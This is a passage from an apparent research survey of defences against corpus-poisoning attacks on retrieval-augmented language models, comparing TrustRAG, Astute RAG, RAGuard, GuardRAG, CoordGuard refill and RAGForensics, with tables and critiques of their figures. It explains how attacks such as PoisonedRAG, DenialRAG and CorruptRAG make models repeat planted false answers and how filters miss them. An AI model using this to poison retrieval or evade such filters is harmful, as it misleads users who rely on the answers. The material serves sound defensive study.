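A small model may know little without documents. In the CoordGuard experiments, Qwen2.5-7B answered only 15.5% of the NQ questions correctly from memory alone, about the same as with poisoned retrieval. Clean retrieval raised accuracy by about 17 percentage points, and filtering an attacked context recovered only about a quarter of that gain. After filtering, the model abstained on only 6.0% of the questions that the attack had hijacked, possibly because the prompt asked for a short answer and did not offer a way to decline.

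Accuracy might improve if the model answered from memory only when it knew the answer and used the filtered documents otherwise. Li and colleagues tested this on one sample of questions. Accuracy on attacked questions rose from 0.216 to 0.282 when they used an answer key to identify which questions the model knew, but hardly rose without the key.

They tried two substitutes for the key. The first was the average probability that the model assigned to the words in its answer, which gave an accuracy of 0.218. This average was lower, rather than higher, on questions the model could answer from memory. The second was how often five sampled answers agreed with each other, which gave 0.219. Agreement was higher on the questions the model could answer (0.89, against 0.67 on the others), but the two groups overlapped too much for this to help. The model contained useful knowledge, but both signals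 were poor guides to when to rely on it.

### Using memory as evidence

Some defences have the model write down what it remembers and treat that as another source. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Astute RAG* because always trusting either memory or the retrieved text would give many wrong answers. They ran 1,000 questions through Google Search and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory conflicted with the retrieved text on 19.2% of them. In those conflicts, memory was right 47.4% of the time and the retrieved text 52.6%.

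Astute RAG works in three steps:

1. The model writes passages from memory, up to a set limit. It can write none if it has no reliable information.
2. It compares these with the retrieved passages, with a label showing where each came from. It groups the passages that agree, identifies conflicts and removes irrelevant material.
3. It proposes an answer from each group, compares how reliable they are and chooses one.

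The option to write nothing is meant to stop the model from inventing evidence. But the model must then detect when it lacks information, and the results from Li and colleagues suggest this is difficult, at least for a small model.

Similarly, in TrustRAG's second stage, the model writes one passage from memory after clustering has deleted suspicious texts. It combines this passage with the surviving documents, removes material that seems malicious or irrelevant, and selects either memory or the documents as the basis for its answer. If clustering has deleted every document, the model has only the passage from memory.

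A model can answer very well without evidence when its training covered the subject. Zhou and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on NQ with five planted texts per question. Accuracy was 2% with no defence, 67% with the clustering stage alone and 83% with both stages. The same model scored 70% with no retrieval. The planted texts should have left little genuine text to read, so most of the recovery probably came from what the model learned in training. The extra prompting may have drawn out more of that knowledge than a plain question did.

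In the tests by Li and colleagues, the second stage made answers worse:

| NQ accuracy with no attack | Zhou and colleagues (Llama 3.1 8B) | Li and colleagues (Qwen2.5-7B) |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 70% | 15.5% |
| TrustRAG, first stage only | 65% | 29.9% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 82% | 21.7% |

Adding the model's memory raised accuracy by 17 points in the left-hand column, where memory was better than the filtered documents, and lowered it by about 8 points in the right-hand column, where memory was much worse. On attacked questions, the second stage in Li and colleagues' tests reduced the attack success rate from 0.313 to 0.270 but also reduced accuracy from 0.187 to 0.167.

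The two teams used different models, questions and prompts, so memory may not explain the whole difference, but the pattern makes sense. Operators often use RAG for material that a model is unlikely to know, such as internal company documents or recent news, so their results will probably be closer to those in the right-hand column.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, Astute RAG was the only RAG method that did about as well as using no retrieval, or better, when every retrieved passage was unhelpful. False passages that agree with each other seem harder to handle. When Zhou and colleagues planted five texts per question, Llama 3.1 8B with Astute RAG scored 61% on NQ, below its 70% without retrieval, and gave the attacker's answer 29% of the time. On HotpotQA it scored 48%, above its 38% without retrieval, but gave the attacker's answer 41% of the time.

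### Attacks on trust in memory

If a defence relies on the model's memory to reject false documents, an attacker can try to make the model override that memory. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) describes an attack that does this with one document per question. Earlier attacks of this kind usually left out the correct answer, since including it might trigger the model's memory of it. The DenialRAG document includes the correct answer and a reason to reject it in favour of the false one.

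The results varied widely between models. These are the attack success rates on NQ:

| Model | No defence | TrustRAG | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 36% | 8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79% | 41% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 60% | 26% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 53% | 77% |

Astute RAG nearly stopped the attack on GPT-5.2 but did little or nothing for the other three models. TrustRAG helped all four, though at least a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. Zhurekbay and colleagues use substring matching to count successful attacks, so some of these successes may not be real.

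Stronger models resisted DenialRAG better, perhaps because it makes a specific claim that they can check against what they learned in training. They were less able to resist CorruptRAG, an older attack that presents the correct answer as out of date. With no defence, CorruptRAG succeeded against GPT-5.5 on 69% to 91% of questions, depending on the dataset, compared with 31% to 44% for DenialRAG. A model's memory is a weak defence against this kind of claim because it can't show whether the answer has changed since training.

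## Does retrieving more documents at the start restore accuracy?

Most attempts at recovery give the model more documents, because its memory is often a poor substitute for them. The simplest method is to retrieve more than the usual five documents at the start. This does little for accuracy on its own, but combined with a filter that deletes mostly poisoned documents, it can restore most of the accuracy lost to the attack.

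### More documents and no filter

If an attacker plants N texts for a question and all of them rank at the top, a system that retrieves k > N texts also gets k − N texts that the attacker didn't write. With N = 5, the poisoned share of the context falls from 100% at k = 5 to 50% at k = 10, 25% at k = 20 and 10% at k = 50.

Zou and colleagues tested retrieving more documents in 2024. On HotpotQA, raising the number of retrieved texts (k) from 5 to 50 lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 99% to 41% for the basic attack and from 94% to 43% for the version that uses the retriever's parameters. Cutting the poisoned share of the texts by nine-tenths therefore cut the attack's success by only a little more than half. The ASR rose again when the attacker planted more than five texts per question. A prompt with 50 texts also takes much more computation to process.

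The measured attack success rate (ASR) at k = 50 was four times the roughly 10% expected if the model picked one of the retrieved texts at random and repeated its answer.

Other tests of a larger k have been no more encouraging. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* still found an ASR of 72% at k = 50 in one setting. *CPA-RAG* (2025) describes a later attack that kept a high success rate as k grew, while the basic PoisonedRAG attack's success rate fell sharply. The protection from dilution therefore depends partly on the attacker using weaker texts.

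### Why one poisoned document can outweigh many others

One poisoned document can influence the answer far more than its share of the prompt suggests, which makes dilution less effective. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports high attack success rates when only about 20% of the retrieved texts are poisoned.

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, ran the PoisonedRAG attack on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and NQ. With one planted passage per question, Llama 3 8B's reply contained the attacker's answer for 60% of the questions from HotpotQA and 64% of those from NQ. With five planted passages, the figures were 96% and 92%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model did hardly better on HotpotQA, at 57% with one passage and 95% with five.

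They then reran the successful attacks with the planted passages one at a time. In the five-passage test, at least one passage produced the attacker's answer by itself in all 96 HotpotQA cases and 91 of the 92 NQ cases. This suggests the attacker doesn't need five passages to make the claim convincing. The extra ones probably help mainly by pushing legitimate passages out of the top five.

These percentages come from substring matching, which overstates the damage. On HotpotQA, the attacker's answer appeared in 17% of replies even when there was no poison. When Dahal and Xiong had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each reply endorsed the attacker's answer, the single passage succeeded on 35% of HotpotQA questions and 42% of NQ questions, which is still a lot for one passage in five.

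Adding correct documents helps only modestly. *MIRAGE* (2025) tested an attack with one poisoned document on the biomedical question set BioASQ. Raising the number of correct documents in the corpus from one to five reduced the attack's success rate only from 78% to 63%. In another example from the paper, GPT-5 preferred a fabricated account of a plane crash to genuine news coverage, apparently because the fabrication was more detailed. It included invented citations to US aviation authorities.

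The documents that a larger k adds usually do less to counter a poisoned text than those five correct ones. An attacker writes a poisoned text to answer a particular question, while the text ranked thirtieth may only mention the same subject. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that for most NQ questions, only one of the top five texts contains the correct answer, even without an attack. Raising k adds mostly irrelevant text, and most of the attacks the paper tested remained highly effective at every k.

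The same benchmark shows what happens when the corpus contains more correct answers. Its developers added extra correct texts to the NQ corpus at two scales and ran the basic PoisonedRAG attack again, with k still at 5 and GPT-4o-mini both answering and judging:

| NQ corpus | Accuracy | ASR | How well the retriever found the planted texts (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27% | 62% | 0.96 |
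| Some correct texts added | 65% | 11% | 0.48 |
| Many correct texts added | 89% | 3% | 0.19 |

Accuracy more than tripled without any filter, partly because of dilution and partly because the added texts outranked many of the planted ones and kept them out of the prompt. A larger k instead lets in any planted texts that had missed the top five. On the middle corpus, it made the CorruptRAG attack more effective, even though it also brought in correct texts.

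*CtrlRAG*, which widens the search only when the model's memory and the retrieved texts disagree, reports an attack success rate of 14% and an accuracy of 95.5%. These add up to more than 100%, so either some replies counted towards both or the two figures come from different questions.

### How many documents does a filter need?

The extra documents have to outweigh the poisoned documents unless a good filter removes the poisoned ones, in which case the extra documents only have to still be there afterward.

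Suppose a system retrieves n documents, of which p are poisoned. The filter deletes all the poisoned documents and a share f of the harmless ones. On average, (n − p)(1 − f) documents survive. To have k left, the system needs to retrieve about

n = p + k / (1 − f).

With five poisoned documents and k = 5, a filter that deletes 3% of harmless documents needs a starting set of about 10 documents. A filter that deletes 55%, as TrustRAG did on NQ in the tests by Cheng and colleagues, needs about 16. At 74%, the highest rate they measured for TrustRAG, the filter needs about 24. These are averages, so an operator who wants k documents nearly every time would need to retrieve more. The formula also assumes that f stays the same as n grows, which isn't true of every filter.

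Retrieving more documents may also help the filter detect poisoned passages. Some detectors check for unusual gaps or spread in the retrieval scores, which appear when a poisoned passage scores much higher than the honest ones around it. Dahal and Xiong tested two of these on the top five HotpotQA passages, with thresholds meant to flag 1% of clean questions. Each detector caught 59 of the 60 successful attacks that used one planted passage but none of the 96 that used five, probably because no honest passage was left for comparison. The top ten would have included some honest passages, but Dahal and Xiong didn't test whether retrieving that many makes the detectors work again.

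### RAGuard: retrieve three times as many, then filter

RAGuard, the defence by Cheng and colleagues, is built around expansion before filtering. (An unrelated defence, *RAGuard* (2026), has the same name.) With k = 5, it works like this:

1. It retrieves the top N = 3k texts, so 15 instead of five.
2. It draws 1,000 random texts from the corpus to find out what normal scores look like.
3. It splits each retrieved text into two parts and measures how hard each part is for a small language model, GPT-2, to predict. It deletes the text if the difference between the parts is in the top or bottom 2.5% of the reference scores.
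4. It also deletes the text if its harder part scores in the top 2.5%.
5. It deletes the text if its similarity to the question is in the top 2.5%.
6. It gives the model up to k of the surviving texts, and searches again with a larger N, such as 2N, only if none survive.

The measure in steps 3 and 4 is

f(R) = −(1/|R|) × Σ log p(rᵢ | the words before rᵢ),

where |R| is the number of words in the text and p is the probability GPT-2 gives to each word. Cheng and colleagues call this perplexity, although strictly it is the logarithm of perplexity. Fluent text gets a low score. A poisoned text often joins a part written for the retriever to a part written for the model, so its two parts can differ a lot in fluency. Step 4 catches texts in which both parts are equally awkward, which step 3 would miss.

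Taken literally, step 5 would delete nearly every retrieved text. In the NQ corpus of 2.7 million texts, about 67,000 are in the top 2.5% in similarity to any given question. The retriever's top 15 would almost always be among them, and so would the next 15. Cheng and colleagues report low false positive rates, so they must have set this threshold differently. An operator who followed the description could get an empty result for most questions, and searching again with a larger N wouldn't help.

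### How well did RAGuard recover?

Cheng and colleagues planted five PoisonedRAG texts per question and used GPT-3.5 to answer:

| Dataset | Harmless texts deleted | Poisoned texts missed | Accuracy with no defence | Accuracy with RAGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 2.8% | 3.8% | 0% | 99.9% |
| MS MARCO | 3.9% | 7.6% | 0% | 97.3% |
| HotpotQA | 9.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 98.8% |

If the retriever finds all five planted texts, the other ten of the 15 are harmless, and about nine or ten of these survive the filter. The model therefore nearly always gets a full set of five. When Cheng and colleagues varied N on NQ, the share of planted texts the filter caught barely changed, but accuracy rose with N and then levelled off, as one would expect if the extra texts were replacing those the filter removed.

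The accuracy figures are hard to believe, though. Cheng and colleagues used the same 100 questions per dataset as Zou and colleagues, whose undefended system answered only 70% of the NQ questions correctly with no attack. The two teams used different models, but that seems unlikely to explain a 30-point difference. Cheng and colleagues don't state how they matched answers.

The missed texts should also have put accuracy several points below 99.9%. The 3.8% missed out of the 500 texts planted for NQ is about 19 texts. If each targeted a different question, the 40% to 48% ASR that Zou and colleagues found on NQ with one poisoned text in five suggests that the attack would succeed on about eight or nine questions. If the missed texts were bunched together, they would fill the whole context for about four questions. However, Cheng and colleagues say they computed accuracy "based solely on the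 remaining clean entries", which might mean that the missed texts didn't count.

On NQ, accuracy began to fall when the attacker planted more than seven texts per question, even though the filter still caught about the same share of them. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of clean evidence, because most questions have at most five relevant clean texts in the corpus.

Crowding alone doesn't explain the decline. Eight poisoned texts in a set of 15 still leave seven places, enough for all five relevant texts if they rank next. Some relevant texts probably rank lower, behind harmless but less useful ones. The filter also misses more poisoned texts when more are planted, even if its miss rate stays the same.

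Cheng and colleagues argue that planting so many texts is impractical because operators would notice and because writing them is expensive. Whether operators would notice depends on how closely anyone watches the corpus. The cost argument is weak because Zou and colleagues needed fewer than three calls to GPT-4 on average to write each text.

### The untested fallback

The second search matters most for a system that has lost all its evidence, but Cheng and colleagues describe it in one sentence. It doesn't appear in their pseudocode, and they don't report how often it ran or test it separately.

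The fallback probably never ran in the main experiments. With ten harmless texts and a false positive rate of 2.8%, the chance of the filter deleting all ten is practically zero if the deletions are independent. It would be needed if an attacker filled all 15 places, or if something made the filter reject a whole set of harmless texts.

Even then, a second search for the "top 2N" texts would add only those ranked 16th to 30th. The other 15 are the texts the filter has just deleted, and the same tests with the same thresholds would delete them again. So RAGuard's accuracy figures are evidence for retrieving 15 texts at the start, but they don't show whether a second search helps after the filter has deleted every text.

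### What RAGuard's theorem guarantees

Cheng and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee. Let ρ be the poisoned share of the corpus and β the chance that a poisoned text gets past all the filters, and write p = ρβ. If p is below ½, the theorem puts accuracy at no less than

1 − e^(−ck), where c = p(½ − p)² / 3.

This can't be the intended result. A better filter makes p smaller, but as p approaches zero, so do c and the guaranteed accuracy. The largest possible c is 1/162, at p = 1/6, so for k = 5 the theorem never guarantees an accuracy above about 3%.

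The error is in the last step of the proof. Let Z be the number of poisoned texts among the k that the model reads, with an average of μ = kp. The proof uses a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how likely a count is to be far above its average:

P(Z ≥ (1 + δ)μ) ≤ e^(−δ²μ/3).

The attack needs at least half the texts, so (1 + δ)μ = k/2, which gives δ = (½ − p)/p. Substituting this gives δ²μ/3 = k(½ − p)²/(3p). The printed constant mistakenly has p in the numerator instead of the denominator.

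Moving it doesn't quite fix the theorem, because this form of the bound holds only when δ is at most 1, which means p is at least ¼. A good filter would have a much smaller p. A version of the bound that is valid for smaller p has the exponent k(½ − p)/3, and for k = 5 it guarantees at most about 57%.

With only five texts, there's no need for a Chernoff bound anyway. If each text is poisoned with probability 0.01, independently of the others, the chance that three or more of the five are poisoned is about one in 100,000. So the arithmetic is repairable. The assumptions are a bigger problem:

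- The theorem assumes that k texts survive filtering, which rules out thin and empty results from the start.
- It assumes that the model answers correctly whenever more than half of those texts are harmless. A single poisoned text in five often defeats the model, and harmless texts may not contain the answer.
- It uses the poisoned share of the corpus. Five texts in NQ's 2.7 million are about 0.0002%, but the attacker writes them to rank at the top, where they make up a third of the 15 retrieved texts.

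The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect recovery in the cases where filtering leaves too little.

### GuardRAG: retrieve twice as many, then delete one group

GuardRAG, by Jiao and colleagues, provides better evidence because its developers tested expansion and filtering both separately and together. It has three stages:

1. It retrieves 2k documents, so ten instead of five. If two have embeddings with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, it keeps only the higher-ranked one.
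2. It groups the remaining documents by the distance between their embeddings, merging the closest groups until the average distance between them exceeds a threshold.
3. It gives each group of three or more a suspicion score and deletes the one with the highest score. If no group has three members, it deletes nothing.

The score is r × log(s + 1) × 1/(σ + ε), where r is the group's similarity to the question, s is the number of documents in it, σ is their average distance from the group's centre, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Large, tight groups that closely match the question get the highest scores.

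GuardRAG calculates the second-stage threshold separately for each question. It finds each document's distance to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances, and sets the threshold halfway across the largest gap between consecutive values. Planted texts are usually close to each other, so the gap tends to separate them from the rest. If the threshold is above about 0.70, GuardRAG sets it to zero, which in effect stops any grouping. This rule is meant to protect clean results, where the documents are often fairly far apart.

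One test question is what title a football statistics body gave to goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. The top five results were all poisoned and gave the answer "World's Best Defender". Each was within 0.37 of its nearest neighbour, while the other five documents were at least 0.61 from theirs. The calculated threshold was 0.49, so the five poisoned documents formed a group, which GuardRAG deleted.

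The sixth document gave the correct title, "World's Best Goalkeeper", and the seventh identified Kasper as Peter Schmeichel's son. The other three were irrelevant. A system that retrieved five documents and filtered them perfectly would have had no documents left, but GuardRAG had both facts needed for the answer.

On the Macungie question, the filter deleted the honest documents along with the poisoned ones. The threshold was 0.697, just below the cap of about 0.702. A slightly higher threshold would have stopped the grouping and saved the honest documents, but it would also have left all five poisoned ones in the prompt.

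### GuardRAG's main results

Jiao and colleagues tested six language models on 100 questions from each dataset, with five planted texts per question. The table gives average accuracy across the models, with the ASR in brackets:

| Attack | HotpotQA | NQ | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, basic | 87.5% (4.0%) | 88.0% (0.8%) | 85.5% (8.0%) |
| PoisonedRAG, with the retriever's parameters | 89.0% (6.0%) | 89.5% (5.7%) | 79.7% (16.2%) |
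| PoisonCraft, which adds text optimised to match the question | 94.7% (2.2%) | 95.7% (4.5%) | 94.8% (2.7%) |

Some of this accuracy may come from what the models memorised in training, especially for a recent model such as GPT-5. But Llama 2 13B, an older model, also did well. Under the basic attack on HotpotQA, it scored 88% with GuardRAG, 54% with the filter from *ReliabilityRAG* and 30% with no defence, all using the same ten documents. So retrieving more documents isn't enough if the defence chooses badly among them.

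### How much of the recovery comes from retrieving more?

Jiao and colleagues tested this in a controlled comparison on HotpotQA, using Llama 2 13B and three poisoned documents per question. They ran the system with five or ten documents, with and without the filter. The last column is calculated from the other two and is a minimum because some replies may contain both answers.

| Documents retrieved | Filter | Accuracy | ASR | Neither answer (at least) |
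|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 22% | 76% | 2% |
| 10 | No | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| 5 | Yes | 60% | 8% | 32% |
| 10 | Yes | 86% | 3% | 11% |

Doubling the number of documents from five to ten added 4 points of accuracy without the filter and 26 points with it. The filter added 38 points with five documents and 60 with ten.

As the last column shows, retrieving ten documents instead of five mainly turned replies that contained neither the correct answer nor the attacker's into correct ones. With five documents, the filter cut the ASR by 68 points but raised accuracy by only 38. Most of the difference consisted of replies with neither answer, in which the model abstained or gave some other answer. Retrieving ten documents reduced the ASR by only another 5 points.

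This makes sense because with five documents, even a perfect filter would leave only two, and both would usually have to be relevant to answer a HotpotQA question. With ten documents, seven are harmless, and the filter deleted only about 3% of these. The model could find what it needed even if several of the seven were irrelevant.

Without the filter, the same extra documents barely helped. They lowered the poisoned share from 60% to 30%, but the three poisoned documents remained and were consistent with each other. Jiao and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied the number of documents further. Retrieving more reduced the unfiltered system's ASR but raised its accuracy only a little, while GuardRAG's accuracy rose much more.

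Memory probably doesn't explain the 86%. In the TrustRAG experiments, Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, answered only 38% of HotpotQA questions correctly without documents, although the questions may have been different.

With 100 questions, chance could move any of these differences by roughly 12 points in either direction, so the 4-point gain may be due to chance, while the 26-point gain is almost certainly real. The full system also removes near-duplicates, which the five-document version doesn't, so the two differ in more than retrieval depth. This probably has little effect, because GuardRAG removed an average of only 0.34 near-duplicates per question on clean HotpotQA questions.

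### Is 86% a full recovery?

GuardRAG scored 90% on clean HotpotQA documents, so its accuracy after an attack was 4 points short of full recovery. That gap is well within the margin of error for 100 questions.

But the 90% was measured with the filter on. GuardRAG deleted 11.4% of the harmless documents on those clean questions, so the 90% already excludes any correct answers lost to those deletions. The better benchmark would be the same system with clean documents and no filter. If that system scored higher than 90%, the real gap would be larger. The comparison does show that, once GuardRAG was running, three poisoned documents per question made little further difference.

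The choice of dataset may also make the method look better than it is. CoordGuard did little harm to answers on clean HotpotQA questions but a lot on clean NQ questions, and Jiao and colleagues ran both the controlled comparison and the clean test on HotpotQA. Their results are good on attacked NQ questions, where the most suspicious group of documents is usually the attacker's, but on clean NQ questions the most suspicious group might be the honest documents that contain the answer. In a stress test where clean passages paraphrased each other, GuardRAG's accuracy fell to 72%.

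### When retrieving more doesn't help

Retrieving more documents helps only if the filter keeps the extra ones. CoordGuard deleted most of the passages when Li and colleagues gave it 20 instead of five, while GuardRAG's clustering removed an average of only 0.8 documents out of ten on clean questions.

Both filters delete at most one group, so the difference probably comes from how they form groups. With more passages, CoordGuard has more ways to link them in a chain, so one group can include most of the results even if many of its members aren't similar to each other. Jiao and colleagues merge groups only when their members are close on average, and their cap stops the grouping when the threshold gets too loose. An operator who wants to retrieve more should check how many clean documents the filter deletes at the new depth, since the rate may differ from the one at k = 5.

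GuardRAG can also miss small attacks. It never deletes a group of fewer than three documents, so one or two poisoned documents will normally get through unless they are grouped with others. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that a small number of poisoned documents may not form a pattern clear enough to detect. Against these attacks, retrieving ten documents only dilutes the poisoned ones.

Finally, extra documents help only if they contain the answer. For nearly half of the attacked scientific claims that Sung and colleagues tested, none of the top ten documents was judged relevant, so doubling k from five to ten would not have helped, however well the filter worked.

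## Does refilling the gap after filtering restore accuracy?

Refilling can restore much of the lost accuracy if the replacement documents are relevant and free of poison. When Li and colleagues refilled the slots that CoordGuard had emptied, the model answered 40% of previously hijacked questions correctly, up from 21%. But they guaranteed that the replacements were clean, which an operator usually can't do.

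### What changes when the system fills the gap afterwards

Refilling after filtering lets the system fetch exactly as many documents as it needs, whereas expanding before filtering requires the operator to guess how many the filter will delete. The system can also use the deleted documents to guide what it searches for or avoids. But the new documents arrive after the filter has run, so they may reach the model unchecked.

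If the filter deletes all the poisoned documents and nothing else, refilling from the same ranking undoes the attack. Poisoned documents push the unpoisoned ones down the ranking but don't change their order, so with the poisoned ones gone, the model gets essentially the same top five documents as it would from a clean corpus.

This also means that refilling normally can't raise accuracy above its level without an attack. In the SciFact tests by Sung and colleagues, about a third of the questions had no relevant document in the top ten even before the attack. Refilling from the same ranking wouldn't help with those.

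### CoordGuard's recovery experiment

Li and colleagues tested refill on NQ, with Qwen2.5-7B answering from five passages. For each question:

1. A keyword search called BM25 finds the 50 best passages in a clean corpus.
2. The researchers add three passages supporting the attacker's answer, and a second retriever, Contriever, picks the top five from the combined pool.
3. CoordGuard deletes the group of passages it finds most suspicious.
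4. The system fills the empty slots with passages from further down the BM25 ranking.

The test used four retrieval seeds and covered the 1,945 cases in which the undefended model had given the attacker's answer. A case is one question under one seed, so a question can appear more than once.

They compared four conditions:

- No refill: the model answers from whatever survived the filter.
- Relevance refill: the system adds the passages most relevant to the question.
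- Dissimilarity refill: the system favours passages that are unlike the deleted group.
- Random refill: the system adds passages at random.

| Refill | Correct | Attacker's answer | Another wrong answer (drift) | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.210 | 0.122 | 0.608 | 0.060 |
| Relevance | 0.402 | 0.083 | 0.501 | 0.014 |
| Dissimilarity | 0.231 | 0.094 | 0.625 | 0.050 |
| Random | 0.237 | 0.107 | 0.602 | 0.053 |

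Relevance refill nearly doubled the share of correct answers, raising it by 19 percentage points (95% confidence interval 17 to 21). The net gain came from fewer drifting answers (about 11 points), fewer abstentions (five) and fewer hijacked answers (four).

The drop in hijacked answers is less certain than the gain in accuracy, because the confidence intervals with and without refill overlap slightly. There was also little room for improvement, since the model gave the attacker's answer to 6.4% of questions even in a separate test with no poisoned passages. The same model had invented those answers as plausible mistakes, so it probably makes some of them without an attack.

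Random refill added less than three points, which could be variation between seeds. It gave the model as many passages as relevance refill did, so the number of passages can't explain the recovery. Accuracy recovered because the passages added by relevance refill were likely to contain the answer.

### Why avoiding the deleted group doesn't work

Choosing passages unlike the deleted ones did no better than choosing at random, even though it should keep similar poisoned passages from coming back.

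Li and colleagues explain that poisoned passages and true evidence are both close to the question. If someone asks who runs OpenAI, a planted passage naming Tim Cook and an accurate one naming Sam Altman are about the same company and the same job. A rule that excludes passages like the first will also tend to exclude the second. It may instead select a passage about OpenAI's offices, which is safe but doesn't answer the question.

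The embedding of a highly relevant replacement can't be very different from that of a highly relevant poisoned passage, whatever the two passages claim. If two passages each have a cosine similarity of s to the question, their similarity to each other must be at least 2s² − 1, which is 0.62 for s = 0.9.

The rule of avoiding the deleted group helps only when the refill source contains passages resembling the attacker's. In this experiment the source contained none, so the rule had a drawback and no benefit.

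### Did accuracy recover fully?

The 1,945 cases include only successful attacks. Across all attacked questions, relevance refill raised accuracy from 0.208 to 0.364, which is higher than the 0.328 the undefended system scored on a clean corpus.

Refill also helped on clean questions where CoordGuard had deleted a harmless group:

| System | Accuracy on these clean questions |
|---|---|
| No defence | 0.219 |
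| CoordGuard, no refill | 0.145 |
| CoordGuard, relevance refill | 0.279 |

This is encouraging, because deleting harmless evidence was CoordGuard's main drawback. But in both tests the refilled system was more accurate than an undefended system with clean documents, and restoring lost evidence shouldn't raise accuracy above that level.

The gain may have occurred because the replacements were better than the passages they replaced. Contriever chose the original five, while the replacements came from the BM25 ranking, so the refilled set may have combined the strengths of two retrievers. If so, part of the gain came from better retrieval, which the operator could have had without a filter. Li and colleagues don't report the comparison needed to check this, between the refilled system and an undefended one that chose its passages in the same mixed way.

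The clean figures also don't fit with the paper's main clean test, in which the undefended system scored 0.328 overall and CoordGuard deleted a group on 90% of questions. If accuracy on that 90% had been 0.219, accuracy on the remaining questions would have to be above 100% to reach 0.328 overall. The refill figures must therefore come from a different run or a narrower set of questions. They are useful for comparing the three systems with each other, but not with the 0.328.

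Even so, the clean result suggests that the order of the steps matters for this filter. Giving CoordGuard 20 passages at the start left clean accuracy well below the undefended level, but when it filtered five passages first and the system then added more, accuracy was above that level. The added passages never went through the filter, so it couldn't delete them as part of a group.

This difference shouldn't appear with a filter that judges each document separately. Working down the ranking until five documents pass gives the same five as retrieving 50, filtering them all and keeping the highest-ranked five, so refilling only saves computation.

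### Why half the hijacked questions still get another wrong answer

Even with relevance refill, 50.1% of the hijacked questions ended in drift. Li and colleagues don't break these answers down, so the reasons below are inferences.

Many of the questions were probably too hard for this system. It missed about two-thirds of NQ questions with no attack and no filter, and neither deleting documents nor replacing them would make those questions easier.

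The replacements may also have been relevant without containing the answer. Most of the clean NQ questions that CoordGuard harmed depended on a single source, and the same may be true of many attacked questions. If CoordGuard deleted that source along with the poison, refilling would not have brought it back, and the system would have needed a second source further down the ranking, which may not have existed.

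Substring matching may have caused some of the drift, because the model had to reply in a few words. If the reference were "Sam Altman", a reply of "Altman" would count as another wrong answer.

The prompt did not give the model an option to decline. Abstention fell from 6.0% to 1.4% with relevance refill, so the extra text may have led the model to guess on questions it would otherwise have declined.

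Giving the model the clean top five passages for the same 1,945 cases would show how much of the drift came from the attack and the filter. If the model also got about 40% right with those passages, refill would have recovered nearly all of the recoverable accuracy.

### Why the replacements were clean

The main result depends on where the attacker's passages were. Li and colleagues added them to the pool of search results for each question but never to the corpus, so the deeper BM25 ranks could not contain them. In the 943 attacked cases the researchers checked, none of the candidates for refill were poisoned.

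In an ordinary attack, the planted passages are in the corpus, and those that miss the top five may rank just below it. Such passages would have been common here, because at least one missed the top five in nearly half of the cases. A system that refilled the gap with the next passages in the same relevance ranking would probably add one of them early, which could let the attack succeed again.

Running CoordGuard again on the refilled set would usually open a new gap, because in always-filter mode it deletes a group from about nine out of ten clean sets. Checking replacements requires a filter that can leave a clean set unchanged.

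### Checking each replacement

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes RAGForensics, a system that checks the replacement texts as well as the originals. When a user reports a wrong answer, it retrieves the top five texts for the question and uses a language model to judge whether each one is meant to induce that answer. It deletes the texts it flags, retrieves again from what remains, and repeats this until five texts pass. If it deletes all five original texts, it retrieves and checks the next five.

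The researchers tested this on 50 hijacked questions for each of three attacks on each dataset, with GPT-4o-mini as the model. They also tried retrieving 50 texts with no filter. The table shows the range of accuracy across the three attacks:

| Dataset | No defence | 50 texts, no filter | RAGForensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 0% | 14–28% | 52–56% |
| HotpotQA | 0% | 10–14% | 40–54% |
| MS MARCO | 0% | 34–46% | 80–84% |

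The first column is zero because the researchers selected questions on which the attack had worked. With only 50 questions, each figure could be off by around 14 points. But the advantage over retrieving more documents is too large and consistent to be chance.

The attack success rate fell to zero on NQ, but 44% to 48% of the questions still didn't get a correct answer. The share was similar in the CoordGuard experiment, which used a different model and a much less precise filter. RAGForensics wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the harmless texts on NQ, so over-deletion can't explain most of the remaining errors. More likely, the corpus search didn't find the answer or the model didn't recognise it. The prompt in this experiment did allow "I don't know", so some of these replies may have been abstentions.

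The check can't run until the model has given a wrong answer, so RAGForensics can't protect the first person who asks. It also tests only whether a text supports that answer, so a replacement that supports a different false answer could pass.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) report in *Who Taught the Lie?* that RAGForensics fails when an attacker disguises the link between a planted text and the answer it is meant to produce. Their system, RAGOrigin, divides the ranking into blocks of k texts and has the model answer from each block alone, continuing down the ranking until enough blocks do not produce the reported wrong answer. RAGOrigin traces poisoned texts rather than refilling the gap, but it could help an operator judge how far down the ranking to go before taking replacements.

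A simpler approach is to apply the original filter to every replacement. In tests by Sung and colleagues, the filter worked down a list of 50 candidates until ten passed or the list ran out. It rejected documents that contained too many of the question's words, giving rare words more weight. At a threshold of 95%, it removed every planted text that copied the whole question.

Sung and colleagues point out that the rule suits this attack unusually well, since a text that copies the question will contain nearly all its words. Lower thresholds can catch subtler attacks, but they may sharply reduce the quality of clean retrieval. A document that answers a question often uses the same words, so the filter can reject it and accept a less relevant, lower-ranked one. The system may still end up with ten documents, but some of them may not be useful. The study didn't test how this affected the model's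 answers.

### A full set of documents can still be a worse one

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, did test the answers. Their filter, GMTP, looks for words that an attacker has inserted to make a document rank higher:

1. It finds the words that contribute most to the document's similarity to the question, up to ten of them.
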